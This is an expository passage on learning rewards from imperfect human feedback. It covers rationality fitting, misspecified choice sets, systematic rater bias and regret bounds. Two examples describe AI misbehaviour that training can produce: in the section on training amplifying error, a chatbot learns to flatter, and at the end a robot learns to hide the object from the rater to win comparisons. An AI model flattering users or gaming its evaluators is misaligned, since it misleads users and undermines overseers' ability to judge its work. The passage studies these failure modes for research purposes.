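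Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fit β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops (where a person halts the robot). They first show people a reward and ask them to give feedback as if it were their own. Because this reward is known, they can choose the β that makes the feedback most likely. They then use that β to infer an unknown reward.

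The method assumes that people can adopt a reward they are given and that they are about as careful with it as with their own. The researchers also fixed the reward scale by considering only rewards of the same overall size. In their 10 × 10 grid world, each of four tile colours had a value, and the squares of the four values added up to 1. Without such a rule, the fitted β would have no fixed meaning for the new reward.

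Assuming too high a β did more harm than assuming too low a one. Suppose a rater wrongly prefers a clip that is worse by 1. Under the true reward, the program gives that answer a probability of 27% if it assumes β = 1, but only 0.005% if it assumes β = 10. One slip can then all but rule out the true reward. If the program assumes a β that is too low, it simply takes longer to become confident. (With too low a β, the reward values themselves were less accurate, but the resulting policies were about as good.)

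Fitting β also helped when raters were biased, not just noisy. Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted comparisons by discounting later rewards in each clip. Even a program that knew the exact bias could recover the reward only when the discount was fairly mild. With discounts that mild, a fitted β led to substantially better policies than the default of 1.

The fitted β reduces the weight the program gives each answer when the answers match the known reward poorly. It doesn't correct a bias, because it doesn't represent which way the rater leans. In these experiments the program inferred each reward from five answers, so caution was justified. With thousands of answers that lean the same way, even a program with a low β assigns high probability to the wrong reward.

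In demonstrations, fitting β helped when the demonstrator was short-sighted but not when the demonstrator was optimistic. Ghosal and colleagues combined short-sightedness with a tendency to judge an experience by its best moment. They measured regret, the agent's shortfall, on a scale where a perfect policy scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the exact model of the bias.

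Seven people then tried the method. Fitting β made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly. The screen showed how long the robot had spent on each colour, which made the task easy. Fitting β did help with demonstrations (p = 0.02), which people gave under time pressure with slippery controls. It helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These tests treat 35 trials from seven people as independent, so they overstate the certainty.

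### When the rater had different options

A program can infer the opposite of the truth if it is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A program that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

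Suppose the cheaper pack is worth 2 more to the shopper, and the robot initially assigns 50% probability to this reward and 50% to its opposite. With β = 1, the probability of the true reward falls to 12% after the shopper buys the more expensive pack once, and to 0.2% after three such purchases.

Freedman and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds with lava. The results were worst when the person's options only partly overlapped with the robot's list of them and the best route was only on the robot's list. The person then sometimes chose the best of several poor routes, which was the worst one on the robot's list. In one case, that route was the longest and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long routes and lava.

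The average loss of return was 2.06 in this group and at most 0.23 in the others. The group's median loss was zero and its largest was 24.7, so most of these mistakes changed nothing and a few did great damage. Some kinds of wrong list did no harm on average. If the person would choose the same route from either of two lists, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other, the mistakes that help exactly balance those that hurt.

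Comparisons mostly avoid this problem because the program records which two items it showed the rater. It can still occur if the rater doesn't look at all of both items. Suppose a rater reads only the first screen of each chatbot answer, and the most useful part of the longer answers comes at the end. The program treats the label as a choice between two complete answers, but the rater compared only their openings. If the better answer usually has the weaker opening, most of the labels will favor the worse answer.

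### Random error and systematic error

More labels reduce random error, which varies from one answer to the next, but not systematic error, which shifts the chance of choosing a given option in the same direction every time.

Suppose the true gap between a long answer and a short one is 1. One rater follows the Bradley–Terry model. Another also has a liking for length, which adds 0.4 to the gap. If p is the rater's chance of choosing the long answer and b is the bias, the expected squared error of the fitted gap after n labels is roughly

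$$b^2 + \frac{1}{n\,p\,(1-p)}$$

The square root of this gives the typical error:

| Labels | Unbiased rater | Biased rater |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 2,500 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Bias accounts for the smaller part of the error in the inferred reward gap with 25 labels, but nearly all of it with 2,500. With 2,500 labels, the 95% interval for the biased rater runs from about 1.3 to 1.5, so nothing in the statistics shows that the true gap is 1.

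Random errors can still bias the inferred reward. If raters sometimes press the wrong button by accident and the formula leaves this out, the inferred gap in reward between two options stays too small however many labels are collected. With enough labels, a systematic habit like the short-sighted planner's doesn't distort the inferred reward if the formula describes it correctly. So whether more labels help depends on whether the formula accounts for the error, and not only on whether the error looks random.

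Systematic error can come from the program's model of the task as well as from the rater. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies comparisons in tasks where the program has to estimate hidden facts about each clip, such as the position of an object out of view. If its model of the task is wrong, the features it attaches rewards to are wrong too. The error in the inferred reward then has two parts, one from the limited number of labels and one from the faulty model.

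Training can turn a small systematic error into a large one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the inferred reward into a true part q, the chance that an answer is acceptable, and a spurious part s:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Suppose a chatbot gives a plain answer and a flattering one equally often, and the plain one is acceptable 60% of the time and the flattering one 40%. If α = 0.8, and s is 1 for flattery and 0 otherwise, the plain answer's reward is 0.48 and the flattering one's is 0.52. In the paper's formula, the trained chatbot gives each answer in proportion to its original probability times e^(r/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger training. With λ = 1, the chatbot flatters 51% of the time, up from 50%. With λ = 0.01, it flatters 98% of the time, and the share of acceptable answers drops from 50% to 40%.

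### Guarantees for learning from imperfect preferences

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total shortfall of the policies an agent uses while it learns, which a bound on the inferred reward doesn't show. In each of K episodes, the agent and a fixed reference policy each act once, and M sources, which can be people or programs, judge which did better. An ideal rater would prefer the agent's behaviour to the reference policy's with some probability. Regret is how far this probability falls short of what the best policy would achieve, summed over all episodes. This differs from the regret by which raters may judge a clip.

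Each source may deviate from the ideal rater in any direction, and the deviation may depend on what has happened before, as long as the deviations in that source's choice probabilities add up to at most ω over all K episodes. The ideal rater may make random errors if the program has the formula for them. Errors outside that formula count towards ω. For example, if the ideal rater chooses A 98% of the time and a real one answers at random a tenth of the time, the real rater chooses A about 93% of the time, a deviation of about 0.05 that counts towards ω.

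Shi and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret, apart from constants and logarithms, is at most

$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

The first term comes from random error and shrinks as more sources answer. The second comes from systematic error, and extra sources don't reduce it, because in the worst case they all err in the same direction. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can do better in general than the larger of the two terms.

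An algorithm that ignores the deviations can do much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which an algorithm that pools all the labels equally, and explores as if they were unbiased, has a regret of about ω√K. With 10,000 episodes, 100 sources and ω = 10, that regret is about 1,000, while the bound for the algorithm that accounts for deviations is about 20. Both figures omit constants, so only the contrast between them is meaningful. The algorithm that accounts for deviations gives less weight to episodes where its estimates are still uncertain, which limits the effect of early deviations on later episodes.

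The guarantee is weak for a rater with a lasting bias. If the choice probabilities are off by 0.05 in every episode, ω is 500 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after 20,000, so the bound on the average regret per episode never falls below about 0.05. The average is guaranteed to approach zero only if the deviations become rarer or smaller during training.

The limit must also hold for any behavior the agent adopts. Suppose a rater misjudges only clips in which a robot's arm hides the object it is meant to grasp, and at first these make up one clip in a thousand. The total deviation looks small, but if the agent learns that hiding the object wins comparisons, it will hide the object in every episode, and ω will then grow in proportion to K.
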